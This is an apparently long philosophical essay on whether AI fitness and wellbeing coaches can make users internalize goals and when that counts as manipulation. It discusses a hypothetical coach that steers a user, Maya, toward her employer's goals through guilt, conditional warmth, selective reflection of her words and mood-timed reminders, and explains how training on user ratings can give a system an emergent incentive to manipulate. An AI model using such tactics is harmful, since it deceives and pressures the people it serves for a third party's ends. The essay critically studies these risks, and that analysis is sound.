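In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim to have seen internalization. They used AI to put participants' faces onto the bodies of fitter people doing wall-sits and crunches. Participants watched the videos every day and then did the exercises to exhaustion. The main study lasted four weeks, beginning with 31 people and ending with 15. In the last week, the video group's improvement still exceeded a comparison group's by 31 percentage points on wall-sits and 28 on crunches. But the video group's interest in the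 exercises had peaked around the end of the first week and then fallen back towards the comparison group's level. He and colleagues reason that something other than novelty must have sustained the improvement. Drawing on interviews, they conclude that people had internalized the fitter self as a standard of their own.

This inference doesn't hold. The videos continued through the last day, so participants still had an outside prompt. They also had to film every session and were paid for each full week. Even without any of that, someone who trains harder in the first week will be stronger in the fourth, whatever she has come to value, and this could explain the result. One finding does support He and colleagues: participants' wish to be like the figure in the video grew over the month. But a daily video of the body you could have seems as likely to produce shame as conviction, and the questionnaires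 didn't distinguish between them. The study would be worth repeating with the videos stopped halfway through and some questions about why people carried on.

### Does low ownership protect anyone?

Nobody has yet shown that an AI coach can bring a user to internalize a goal the AI introduced, and nobody has properly tested it. A proper test would need an AI that introduces the goal, weeks of coaching towards it, and, after the coaching has stopped, questions about the user's reasons for pursuing it. None of these trials has all three. Several also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so their disappointing results are weak evidence about what a better coach could do.

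Feeling little ownership of AI-written goals gives people only limited protection from a sponsor's aims. In Chi and colleagues' study, low ownership made people less likely to act on such goals, but nearly half still said they had acted on at least two. An employer who wants Maya to answer messages at midnight would struggle to make her adopt that goal as her own, but might settle for her acting on it if it cares only about behaviour. The larger loss of ownership among unconfident people doesn't show that they are safer, because it concerns how they felt about the goals, not whether they acted on them.

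A system may also be able to raise ownership without giving the user any more control. In *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026), a language model built small behaviour-change apps for people on the spot. When the model received a list of their interests, people felt more ownership of the app and found it more personal, although the list gave them no larger part in building it. Letting people revise the app gave them more control but had no detectable effect. This suggests that people can feel something is theirs merely because it suits them. However, the study was a single session with 300 people, it concerned ownership of a tool and not a goal, and none of the AI-built apps beat a plain fixed one on the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance.

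Low ownership therefore seems to result from a crude method, and a better method could probably overcome it. Chi and colleagues advise designers to let the user write the first draft and have the AI ask questions and suggest changes. They would also have the system ask whether the goal feels like the user's own and, if it doesn't, keep working on it with her. This is sensible for a goal the user brought, but if the coach introduced the goal, it is also a way of wearing down her reluctance, and a company could go further and tune its coach on her answers.

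Maya's coach might spend several evenings asking what makes her mornings stressful, show a little more interest whenever she mentions unread messages, and then invite her to put a plan into her own words. She would type "I want to clear my inbox before bed" herself. If a researcher then asked her to rate how far the goal was her own, she might well give it a six out of seven.

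## Whether endorsing a goal makes the way it was acquired acceptable

Suppose Maya means her six out of seven, and clearing her inbox before bed has fully become her own goal. Someone defending the coach could then argue that she has no complaint on the score of autonomy:

1. A fully internalized goal is one that the person endorses, meaning that she approves of it on reflection.
2. A person who acts on goals she endorses acts autonomously.
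3. Influence that leaves a person acting autonomously does not wrong her autonomy.
4. So a coach that brings a user to internalize a goal fully does not wrong her autonomy.

The conclusion is narrow, since the coach might still have damaged her health or treated her unfairly. But it would rule out what is probably most people's first complaint about case B, that the coach interfered with her thinking.

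Self-determination theory makes the opening claim nearly true by definition. Exceptions are possible when internalization falls short of integration, its fullest form. Maya could think running is important and still wish she cared about it less, because it takes up the hour she had with her children. But if she has fully internalized the goal, she endorses it, and the argument depends on how much her endorsement justifies.

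### Wanting to want it

The idea that endorsing a desire makes it one's own owes much to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt compares addicts who crave a drug. One hates his craving and fights it, while another is glad to have it. Both have a *first-order* desire for the drug, but they differ in their *second-order* desires, which are desires about what to desire. The unwilling addict takes the drug against his will when he gives in, while the willing addict acts on a desire he has made his own.

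Gerald Dworkin applied a similar idea to autonomy, which he came to describe as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order ones. His view only partly supports the coach's defender, because in *Autonomy and Behavior Control* (1976) he also required *procedural independence*, meaning that the person must have come to identify with her desires without hypnosis, manipulation or anything similar. Frankfurt refused to add such a condition. He held that it makes no difference how someone came to identify with a desire, and he later accepted that a person given a whole new character by a manipulator is responsible for what he then does.

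Ryan and Deci (2006), in *Self-Regulation and the Problem of Human Autonomy*, draw on this tradition when they define the opposite of autonomy as controlled regulation, "without self-endorsement". Bradshaw and Ryan, in *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, add that a few self-report questions are often enough to assess autonomy. These questions measure how a person relates to her goal now. Deci and Ryan do care about pressure, but mainly because they expect it to prevent integration. If a manipulative coach somehow produced integration, their definition would give them little reason to deny that the result was autonomous.

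In lecture notes for a 2009 course at MIT, the philosopher Richard Holton points out that Frankfurt is concerned with whether a person endorses her desire, whereas the psychologists Deci and Ryan are concerned with whether she endorses her action. Holton imagines a parent who is forced to do something wicked to protect a child. The parent endorses the love behind the act but not the act itself. Similarly, Maya might answer messages at midnight because she fears losing the job that feeds her children, and resent the habit while endorsing the motive. In Case B, however, she is glad of the goal and would keep to it even if her job didn't depend on it, so she counts as autonomous on either account.

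Holton also suspects that whether an obligation makes people feel unfree depends on where they believe it comes from. He cites experiments in which rewards for doing a specific task harmed motivation more than rewards for taking part, because people saw the task rewards as a stronger attempt to manipulate them. If he is right, people feel less autonomous when they notice manipulation, so a coach that manipulated Maya without her noticing might not change her questionnaire answers.

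Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, asks when a person has to endorse a desire for it to count as autonomous. If she must endorse it while she has it, the contented addict counts as autonomous, which some philosophers want to deny. If she must endorse it beforehand, someone who never wanted children but adopts a child and comes to adore her doesn't count as autonomous. Appealing to second-order desires doesn't help much, because they often change along with first-order ones. Once Maya values late replies, she will probably also want to be someone who values them.

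### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele devised one of the best-known thought experiments against judging autonomy by endorsement alone. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and on reflection she approves of living this way. Beth has thought just as carefully about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. He fails to persuade her, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values and remove any that compete with them. Beth now loves working all day, and on reflection she endorses her life as fully as Ann endorses hers.

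According to a *present-state* account, autonomy depends only on what a person is like now, so the two women must be equally autonomous. Mele thinks, and many readers agree, that Ann runs her own life and that Beth, in this respect, no longer does. If they are right, autonomy also depends on how a person came to be the way she is, as *historical* accounts hold.

*Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Bullet Biting* (Mele, 2013) discusses people whose values brainwashing has radically reversed. In the paper, valuing something means being drawn to it and believing it good. Beth, one of these people, does both, so she isn't struggling against an alien urge. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) describes a similar Beth, who after her manipulation wants to study and also wants to want to. It treats her as a problem for any view on which endorsement is enough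 for responsibility, and notes that some philosophers respond that responsibility requires a history free of manipulation.

In both Case B and Mele's story, an employer wants more work from someone who has other things in her life. But the dean's team removed whatever might have led Beth to object, while Maya keeps her other values during several weeks of talking to her coach and can tell it to stop. Mele also notes a worry that the brainwashed Beth is no longer the same person, which doesn't arise for Maya. So Beth's case shows that endorsing a goal isn't always enough to make the way it was acquired acceptable, but it doesn't yet show that Maya's endorsement falls short.

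Whether endorsing a goal makes the way it was acquired acceptable depends on what went wrong with Beth, the manipulated agent in Mele's example. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* sets out two rival explanations of why manipulated people seem unfree. One is that they lack ultimate control over their actions. That would count against Ann's freedom too, if her values trace back to causes she never controlled. The other is that manipulation damages the capacities a person needs to think and choose, yet Beth seems to reason as well as Ann does.

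Many historical theorists say instead that the dean *bypassed* Beth's capacities, which still worked but played no part in the change. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists the capacities they mean, including those for critically assessing, endorsing and sustaining one's values. This describes Beth's case better, but it also applies to much of ordinary life. Advertising, background music and a friend's good mood may all change what people want without giving them anything to assess. So theorists of bypassing don't hold that a single bypassed attitude is enough to remove someone's responsibility. In another of Mele's cases, Carl has sworn off snacks for six months and feels a few moderate cravings each day. If somebody planted one more such craving in him and he gave in, it would be odd to say that he couldn't help it.

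Maya's case falls somewhere between Beth's and Carl's. The coach engaged her capacity to assess evening replies if it argued for them, but bypassed that capacity slightly, perhaps forty times, if it grew warmer whenever she mentioned unread messages. No single instance affected her much more than the craving affected Carl. The combined effect could still be large, and we can't learn how to add up small influences from cases with one dramatic intervention.

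### Nobody chose where they started

A defender of the coach might reply that Ann didn't choose her values either. Perhaps her parents praised her only when she worked. Everyone's values began with genes, family and luck, so if unchosen origins ruled out autonomy, nobody would be autonomous.

Requiring an endorsement to have a good history may also lead to a regress. Suppose Maya's endorsement of running counts only if she autonomously acquired the standards by which she judges it. She must then have judged those standards by earlier ones, also autonomously acquired, and so on back to when she was an infant and had no standards.

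John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) avoids this regress by setting a weaker requirement. The person needn't have chosen the process that gave her a desire, but she must not have resisted it when she attended to it, or must be such that she wouldn't have resisted if she had. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and her lack of resistance can't be due to anything that inhibits reflection. An ordinary upbringing can meet these conditions without any earlier autonomous choice, so no regress arises. The easy-going Beth doesn't meet the conditions, because she would surely have resisted the dean's team.

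But this depends on whether we ask Beth before or after the change. The Beth who now lives for philosophy might read the dean's file and thank him. If her opinion settles the matter, brainwashing is acceptable whenever it is thorough enough to leave the victim grateful. If the earlier Beth's opinion settles it, we need some reason to prefer the judgement of a self that no longer exists. That standard would also count against the way a child or a new country has changed many people's lives for the better, if their earlier selves would have objected.

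Christman's condition is more useful when a person can judge the goal and the method separately. If Maya came to love running because an AI coach guilt-tripped her, she could reread its messages a year later and be appalled. Her love of running gives her no particular reason to approve of the messages, and she can object to them without wishing she had never started running.

A person's preferences can change without anyone manipulating her. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls preferences like this *adaptive* because they shift, without the person noticing, to fit what she can get. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to like what one has. If all of Maya's colleagues reply at night and she can't realistically refuse, she may come to like replying because that is more comfortable than resenting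 it every evening.

A partial test for sour grapes is whether Maya would stop replying after six if her employer announced that nobody had to and she believed it. The example stipulates that she would carry on even if her job didn't depend on it, which is evidence against the simplest sour-grapes explanation. It doesn't rule out that explanation altogether, because a preference that began as resignation can persist after its cause is gone.

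How easily Maya could drop the goal also matters. Mele calls a value *unsheddable* over some period if the person can neither get rid of it nor significantly weaken it in that time. Beth may be unable to shed hers for now, but Maya could probably lose her taste for late replies over a few weeks if she decided to. If she thinks it over and keeps the goal, that choice becomes part of its history, and a bad beginning may matter less each year. But this assumes that the influence has stopped, as it did when the dean's team left, and a coach's influence continues every week.

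### The dean still did something wrong

Even if Frankfurt is right that Beth is fully autonomous from the moment the brainwashers leave, it still seems obvious that the dean wronged her. He had no right to rearrange her values, and the fact that she runs her own life afterwards doesn't change what he did. Similarly, someone who breaks into a house and tidies it has still broken in, even though the owner keeps the house and it is now clean.

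Philosophers also discuss cases in which no person causes the change. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses one by Xiaofei Liu, who adapted it from a case by Derk Pereboom. Suppose, to adapt it again, that lightning had given Beth the same new values. Whatever the brainwashing did to her autonomy, the lightning would have done too, but nobody would have wronged her. So whether someone is autonomous is a separate question from whether others have respected her autonomy.

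This makes the argument for the coach weaker than it first looked. People who side with Mele will deny that endorsing her goals is enough to make Beth autonomous. People who side with Frankfurt can accept that it is enough and still say that she could have been wronged. So neither side has to accept that full internalization makes what the coach did acceptable.

Its defender can also point out that Beth and Maya are both glad of what happened. Even if being glad afterwards doesn't show that a person was autonomous all along, perhaps it shows that she has nothing to complain about.

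### Approval that the influence produced

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized a version of this idea in *Nudge* (2008). A *nudge* changes how options are presented without removing any of them or making them much harder to choose, as when a cafeteria lists the healthier dishes first. Thaler and Sunstein propose evaluating nudges by whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves".

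In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) tests whether a person endorses a nudge by imagining her after it, with all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and no irrational habits of thought, and considering whether she would assent to it. She must be glad that someone nudged her, not merely glad of the choice. Otherwise the test would allow nudging a person who would rather make her own mistakes.

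Even if this interview never takes place, someone has to decide which habits count as irrational. Pettigrew considers a nudge that raises a person's pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month. Whether she would assent depends on how much she cares about her retired self, and people disagree about how little someone can care about the future without being irrational. Hausman (2022) raises a related objection in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*. Thaler and Sunstein appeal to people's "purified" preferences, but behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of the alternatives to begin with.

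Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, concedes part of this. Sometimes people already know what they want and the nudge helps them find it, and sometimes they need help with self-control. Reminding Maya at half past ten that she wanted to be in bed by eleven could be either. But in other cases people would be content with the result of any of several nudges, or the nudge itself produces the preference by which they judge it. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose default health plan is a cheap one called Bronze. She prefers it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world her default is a more generous plan, and she prefers that one. Her approval is sincere in both worlds, so we can't use it to decide which default to set.

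In a 2019 paper, L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised a harder version of this problem, involving what Paul calls *transformative experiences*, which change a person's core values. In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), they conclude that the test gives no unique answer for decisions about such experiences, because people might be happy with either choice.

Pettigrew describes a case similar to bad coaching. He imagines being firmly against adopting a child because he prefers his friends and his volunteer work. The government pushes him into adopting with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, and within months he loves the child more than anything. When he learns of these methods, he says he is happy the government used them. The methods therefore pass the test of later endorsement, even after full disclosure, though they seem plainly incompatible with his autonomy.

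Elizabeth Harman had already identified a flaw in the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it" when people apply it to their own choices. In Pettigrew's retelling of one of her examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one, so she will be glad she didn't wait, but that is still a bad reason not to wait. Howard (2015) argues in *Transforming Others* that this reasoning also has limits when one person decides for another.

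Deborah's later gladness is reasonable because she loves a particular child, but it isn't a judgement that she chose well. Maya's gladness may be similar if running has brought her friends she would hate to lose. It is harder to see what about an empty inbox would justify that kind of attachment.

### Asking before and after

An obvious repair is to require approval at both times, and Pettigrew considers it. The man who didn't want to adopt would have objected beforehand, so the push fails. The repair would also separate Maya's two cases in the way most people expect. Before the coaching she would probably have welcomed encouragement to run and refused encouragement to answer messages at night. (Whether she can authorize a change in advance is a further matter.)

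But Pettigrew thinks the repair still goes wrong, and illustrates this with numbers for how much a person values each life:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so a push towards it passes a test based on endorsement. But adopting takes this person from a life they value at about 120 to one they value at 12. Pettigrew proposes that people judge a life by a weighted average of the values their present and future selves would give it. If the present self counts for three quarters and the future self for one quarter, parenthood is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. That is less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the push fails, as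 it should.

For the happy parent, the same calculation gives adopting a value of ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free. Pettigrew therefore concludes that the government may nudge this person to adopt after all.

This might be right about adoption, but it is worrying as a rule for coaches. Suppose Maya values quiet evenings at 12 and evenings of answering messages at 8, and would still value quiet evenings at 12 later if the coach left her alone. With the same weights, ¾ for her present self and ¼ for her later self, the coach passes beforehand if it can make her later self value the messages at more than 24, because ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 24 = 12. She will also approve afterwards if she then gives her new self at least as much weight as her old one. The more intense the enthusiasm a coach can create, the more easily it passes, which is the opposite of what one would want from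 a safeguard against manipulation.

Pettigrew's view offers Maya some protections. She may give little weight to a future self she doesn't recognize, and none to one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She can also count the manipulation against the life it leads to. But she is unlikely to find a love of prompt replies abhorrent, and her later self may no longer mind how she acquired it. Pettigrew also admits that people often haven't decided how much weight to give their future selves. Someone else then has to guess, and in case B that would be the coach or Maya's employer.

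### What Maya's gladness is evidence of

Maya's endorsement is evidence about whether the change was good for her. If she is sincere, she isn't running or replying merely because somebody is watching. She has probably found some fit between the goal and what she now cares about, and having lived with it, she knows more than an outsider about what it does to her evenings. But she judges her experience by values that the coach may have altered.

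Maya's endorsement of the goal is much weaker evidence about how the coach treated her. As an invented example, suppose that half of all coaches use honest reasons and half use guilt, and that 80% of users coached honestly end up endorsing the goal, compared with 60% of those coached with guilt. Maya's endorsement would then raise the chance that her coach was honest only from 50% to about 57%, while her rejection of the goal would lower it to about 33%, so her rejection would be the stronger evidence. Her endorsement becomes weaker evidence as manipulation becomes more effective, and it would be no evidence at all if guilt worked as well as honest reasons.

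Maya's love of running is no better evidence of honest coaching than her love of a clear inbox, even though nobody would ordinarily investigate a coach whose user had taken up running and loved it. Case B looks worse partly because the employer had a motive to manipulate her, which is a reason for suspicion whether or not she endorses the goal.

Her answer is better evidence if she gives it after reading the coach's messages and instructions and learning who paid for it. Even then it isn't conclusive, as Pettigrew's contented father shows. It also helps to ask what she thinks of the messages as well as the goal, and whether she would be happy for the same coach to talk to her sister that way. If she objects to how the coach talked to her, something probably went wrong, and she can say so without giving up running.

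## Manipulation and how it differs from coaching

If Maya reread her coach's messages and disliked them, she might well say that it had manipulated her. Manipulation is hard to define, however. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from a broad description of it as a means of getting someone to do what she wasn't initially inclined to do. That description covers any coach that successfully introduces a goal, even one that only shows Maya the evidence on running. A definition that separates manipulation from coaching also has to specify what kind of means is used.

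Philosophers usually begin by distinguishing manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) illustrates the latter two with a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work later in summer. She persuades them if she argues that customers shop later on long evenings, or if she offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she threatens their jobs, because that leaves them no acceptable alternative. Either way, the staff understand what she is doing and decide for themselves how to respond.

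*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lists ten manipulative tactics a person might use after running out of good arguments, such as guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, playing on fears and threatening to sulk. An AI coach could use nearly all of them. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, these tactics have in common.

### Influence the user can't see

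Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator influences someone's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour without her conscious awareness, or in a way that keeps her from becoming aware of it by undermining assumptions she can usually rely on.

The part about assumptions matters because nobody notices everything that affects their decisions. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials want her to stop. But suppose the alcohol lobby had paid officials to print the warnings, hoping that people would drink instead. Susser and colleagues would call that influence hidden, even though the picture would be just as visible. Case B is similar if Maya assumes that her sleep coach mentions her inbox to help her sleep, when her employer told it to.

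The standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is an open guilt trip. If the coach tells Maya that people who skip a run let their families down, she can see what it is doing, and most people would still call this manipulative. Susser and colleagues deny that such open influence is manipulation. They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink, and whose friends parade martinis in front of her. They say her friends have coerced her if she can't resist, and have persuaded her with bad reasons if she can resist but doesn't. They would say the same about guilt.

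This reply seems too simple. Guilt can make it harder for Maya to weigh her reasons without making it impossible, and knowing where the guilt comes from doesn't always make it go away. Even if the reply is right, it shows only that "manipulation" is the wrong word for the guilt trip, which would still be a bad way to coach someone.

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, discuss the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with interventions that shape their behaviour. They argue that the charge of manipulation has more force against the structure as a whole than against particular interactions. This suggests another reason to doubt that manipulation has to be hidden, since a system that shapes the habits of thousands of employees for whoever pays would remain in place even if every employee knew how it worked.

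### Influence that gets around her reasoning

Another definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as the dean's brainwashers did with Beth. Subliminal advertising would also qualify if it worked as well as people imagine. But this definition is too narrow, because guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration can be manipulative even though they give Maya something to think about and so don't completely bypass her reasoning.

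A definition of manipulation that includes any non-rational influence covers too much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who dresses up for an interview gives the interviewer almost no evidence about what she is like on an ordinary day. She is relying on a non-rational effect, but it would be odd to accuse her of manipulation.

More recent versions say that manipulation *subverts* reasoning by using it. On Massimo Renzo's account, as the encyclopedia describes it, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This fits the case of Maya, the guilt-tripped runner, who has good reasons to run but whose coach has got her running for a bad one. It also explains how someone can manipulate a person into doing what is good for her.

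The difficulty is deciding which reasons count. Suppose the coach plays on Maya's wish to please her manager to get her to answer messages at night. She may be responding to her reasons quite well if they depend on what she currently wants, but probably not if they depend on what is good for her. A coach's designer would have to settle which view is right before using the definition to judge case B.

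### Influence meant to make her fall short

In a 1996 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle starts from the idea that there are norms for mental states. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person should attend most to what matters most for her choice. Noggle defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such norms. Lying is one kind of manipulation. The coach also manipulates Maya if it tries to make her feel more ashamed of a missed run than it warrants.

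Noggle judges manipulation by the manipulator's own standards. A human coach who sincerely believes that skipping a run is shameful therefore doesn't manipulate Maya by making her feel ashamed, though he may be giving her terrible advice. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which would count his influence as manipulation despite his sincerity. Noggle's approach, which Werner (2024) calls influencer-centred in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, is awkward to apply to a language model because it is unclear whether the model has standards of its own for how ashamed Maya ought to be.

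Emotional blackmail is a counterexample to both versions of the account. Suppose a friend tells Maya he will be unpleasant all weekend unless she runs with him, and he means it. He is manipulating her, even though she is right to believe him and her dread of the weekend is reasonable. *Interpersonal Manipulation* grants that the account explains many standard cases and avoids counterexamples that defeat rival accounts, but argues that it still fails.

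In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and he agrees in order to stay on good terms with her. Cases like this lead some philosophers to count pressure as manipulation when it falls short of coercion. Several philosophers simply say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This fits the examples better than any single account, but it doesn't explain why both count as manipulation.

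### When nobody meant to manipulate

All these accounts were written with human manipulators in mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider how to describe cases where an AI system learns to influence people in ways its designers never intended. They propose four axes along which definitions of manipulation can differ: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

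A system has an *incentive* to do something if doing it raises its reward during training. Suppose a coach responds to missed runs with cheerful reassurance 90% of the time and slight coolness the other 10%. Users' later ratings serve as the reward, and they average 0.60 after reassurance and 0.70 after coolness, perhaps because the coolness led people to run more and they were pleased with themselves. The overall average is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.61. Cool replies score 0.09 above that average, so training makes them more common. This happens even though nobody asked for coolness, and it doesn't require the program to represent how coolness affects people.

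Carroll and colleagues describe how to look for such incentives with a causal diagram. In this example, the coach's message affects Maya's attitude, her attitude affects her rating, and her rating is the reward, so the system has an incentive to change her attitude. If a stranger who had no contact with Maya rated each message instead, the reward would no longer depend on her attitude, though the system would still have an incentive to impress the stranger. Incentives to influence people also tend to grow when a system has more power over them and when training rewards results further in the future. Both conditions are likely in a coach that talks to someone for months.

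An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since the system may never learn during training what would raise the reward. The behaviour can also appear without the incentive, because a language model can learn guilt trips by imitating the people in its training data. It therefore helps to look at *intent* as well. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They state that this doesn't imply it has a mind like ours. One possible test is to change the situation so that coolness makes people run less. If the system adapts, the coolness was probably serving a purpose.

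Definitions of manipulation written for humans are hard to apply here. Susser and colleagues require someone to intend the hiding, so coolness that emerged from ratings wouldn't count as manipulation if nobody had planned or noticed it. It presumably would count if the company noticed it, kept it because it worked, and chose not to tell users. Marcia Baron's view, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, holds the company to a stricter standard, because a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how she achieves it. A developer who rewards a coach for ratings and never checks how it earns them seems to fit that description.

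*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Surveys measure it poorly, because asking people whether an AI changed their behaviour may make them more likely to say yes.

*Harm* is the hardest to define. Under one definition, an action harms Maya if she would have been better off without it, but applying this requires an estimate of how she would have changed anyway. She might, for example, have taken up running with a friend. But without a harm requirement, a definition that counts all intentional influence as manipulation would also cover a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn.

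A coach that manipulates Maya might wrong her even if it is correct about what is good for her. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two objections to manipulation: it fails to respect people's autonomy, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who probably know less about their lives. The second objection is weaker when the coach has a year of Maya's sleep data, but having that data does not weaken the first.

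### Seven things a coach might do

The table applies the three main definitions to some ordinary coaching moves. The verdicts are rough, because much depends on details.

| Coaching move | Is it hidden influence? | Does it subvert her reasoning? | Does it aim at a faulty belief, desire or emotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a true reason | No, if the motive is clear | No | No |
| Choosing which true reasons to give | Often | If it keeps back what she needs to decide | If it makes her overrate one consideration |
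| Repeating back only what she says in favour of change | Usually | Probably | If it makes her seem keener than she is |
| Praise | Rarely | Rarely | If the praise is exaggerated |
| Reminders timed to low moods | Yes, unless she knows | Yes, if they exploit the mood | Usually |
| "You are a runner" | Rarely | If it stands in for a reason | If it isn't true yet |
| Warmth that depends on progress | Until she notices | Probably | Not always |

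On all three accounts, the coach may truthfully tell Maya that running might improve her sleep, but it would be wrong to secretly wait until she feels low because she is easier to influence then. Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". (Facebook called the reports misleading and denied that the tool was for targeting advertisements.) The timing isn't bad in itself, though. If running cheers Maya up and she has asked for a nudge on bad days, the reminder is useful precisely when she feels low.

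Selecting true reasons is harder to judge, because a coach can't mention everything. Carroll and colleagues give the example of discouraging someone from taking a flight by telling them about real, recent plane crashes. Every statement is true, but the person ends up with a distorted view of the risk.

A coach can't avoid selecting which reasons to mention, but that doesn't justify selecting whatever works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudging with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. A coach should presumably choose the reasons that matter most to Maya's decision. If it praises evening replies for clearing her inbox, it should also mention what they will do to her sleep.

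Repeating Maya's words selectively is a subtler version of the same thing. Counsellors who practise motivational interviewing listen for what clients say in favour of change and often reflect it back. Suppose Maya says, "I know I should run, but the evening is the only time I get with the children." The coach replies, "You know you should run," leaving out the children, whom an honest reflection would include. Maya can see that the coach is repeating her words, but she probably can't see the rule that drops the other half of her sentence every time. After a month, her own apparent enthusiasm may lead her to overestimate how much she wants to run.

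Praise seems mostly harmless. "Three runs this week, well done" is open and deserved. Telling her she is a runner is more doubtful, for reasons that depend on the definition of manipulation. The coach says it openly, so it need not be hidden influence. After two runs it is false, which is a problem on Noggle's account if the coach's designers know that and want her to believe it. It may be a fair description after a year, but it could still subvert her reasoning if the coach uses it to stop her asking whether running is worth her evenings.

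The accounts of manipulation disagree most about conditional warmth, where the coach is friendlier after good weeks. On the hidden-influence account, this stops being manipulation once Maya notices it. That seems wrong, because she may know exactly why the coach has become less friendly and still exercise to get the friendliness back. She needn't have any false belief either. The account of manipulation as pressure explains this case best, and the motive that pressure produces is close to what Deci and Ryan call introjection.

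### Being respectful because it works

Autonomy support, which means offering reasons and sympathy without pressure, looks like the opposite of manipulation, but psychologists recommend it partly because it is supposed to help people internalize goals. *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (Shah, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) cites self-determination theory's claim that supporting autonomy is the best way to sustain motivation and wellbeing. It also says that users' compliance should reflect genuine choice, not social pressure. Suppose a company cares only about the motivation, and has its coach treat Maya respectfully because that is the most reliable way to get her running. Is the respect manipulative?

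The best argument that coaching isn't manipulation is that a coach can influence people by giving them good reasons. People don't think a teacher is manipulating her students when she chooses the clearest explanation because it works, since it works by helping them understand. Similarly, if Maya, a user, takes up running because the coach gave her a good reason, the coach has influenced her through her own judgement. She would also have little cause to feel tricked if she read an instruction telling the coach to explain the benefits honestly, listen to her doubts and let her decide.

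Even nudges needn't prevent someone from reasoning well. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) describes nudges as working through people's tendency to use simple rules for deciding, such as taking the first option that is good enough. Many of these rules are sensible, and a person can set one aside when she sees a better way to decide. So the fact that a designer predicted Maya's response doesn't show that she reasoned badly.

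Parmer also supplies the best argument on the other side. A designer who knows how people guide themselves can use that knowledge to lead them to his own ends. Maya might reason carefully from true premises about her inbox and reach exactly the conclusion her employer wanted. The experimenters who got people to value a dull task used much the same method. Sympathy can be used this way too. "I know you're exhausted" is not a reason to run, and if the coach says it because people who feel understood argue less, it is using sympathy to weaken the runner's resistance.

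One way to develop this worry is to use Moti Gorin's description of manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. A company that cared only about results would give good reasons while they worked and switch to bad ones if those worked better. Even if Maya never received a bad reason, she would be getting good ones only because they were effective, and she would be wrong to take them as a sign that the company cared whether they were good.

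Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, goes further and argues that even the best nudges take something away from autonomy. He distinguishes two things that people value under that name, *sovereignty* (having the final say) and *non-alienation* (living in line with one's deep commitments). Suppose a man keeps kosher but struggles to resist bacon. A cafeteria owner who knows this places the bacon away from eye level, and the man doesn't take it. He keeps his sovereignty, because he could easily have reached for the bacon, and he lives up to his commitments. On Enoch's view, the nudge still takes something away from his autonomy.

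Enoch replies that full autonomy also requires the man to live up to his commitments *because* he had the final say. He compares this to an archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke, which falls short of the full achievement even if she is skilled. In the cafeteria, a good explanation of why the man left the bacon has to include where the owner put it, so his own choice explains less than it would have if he had simply resisted.

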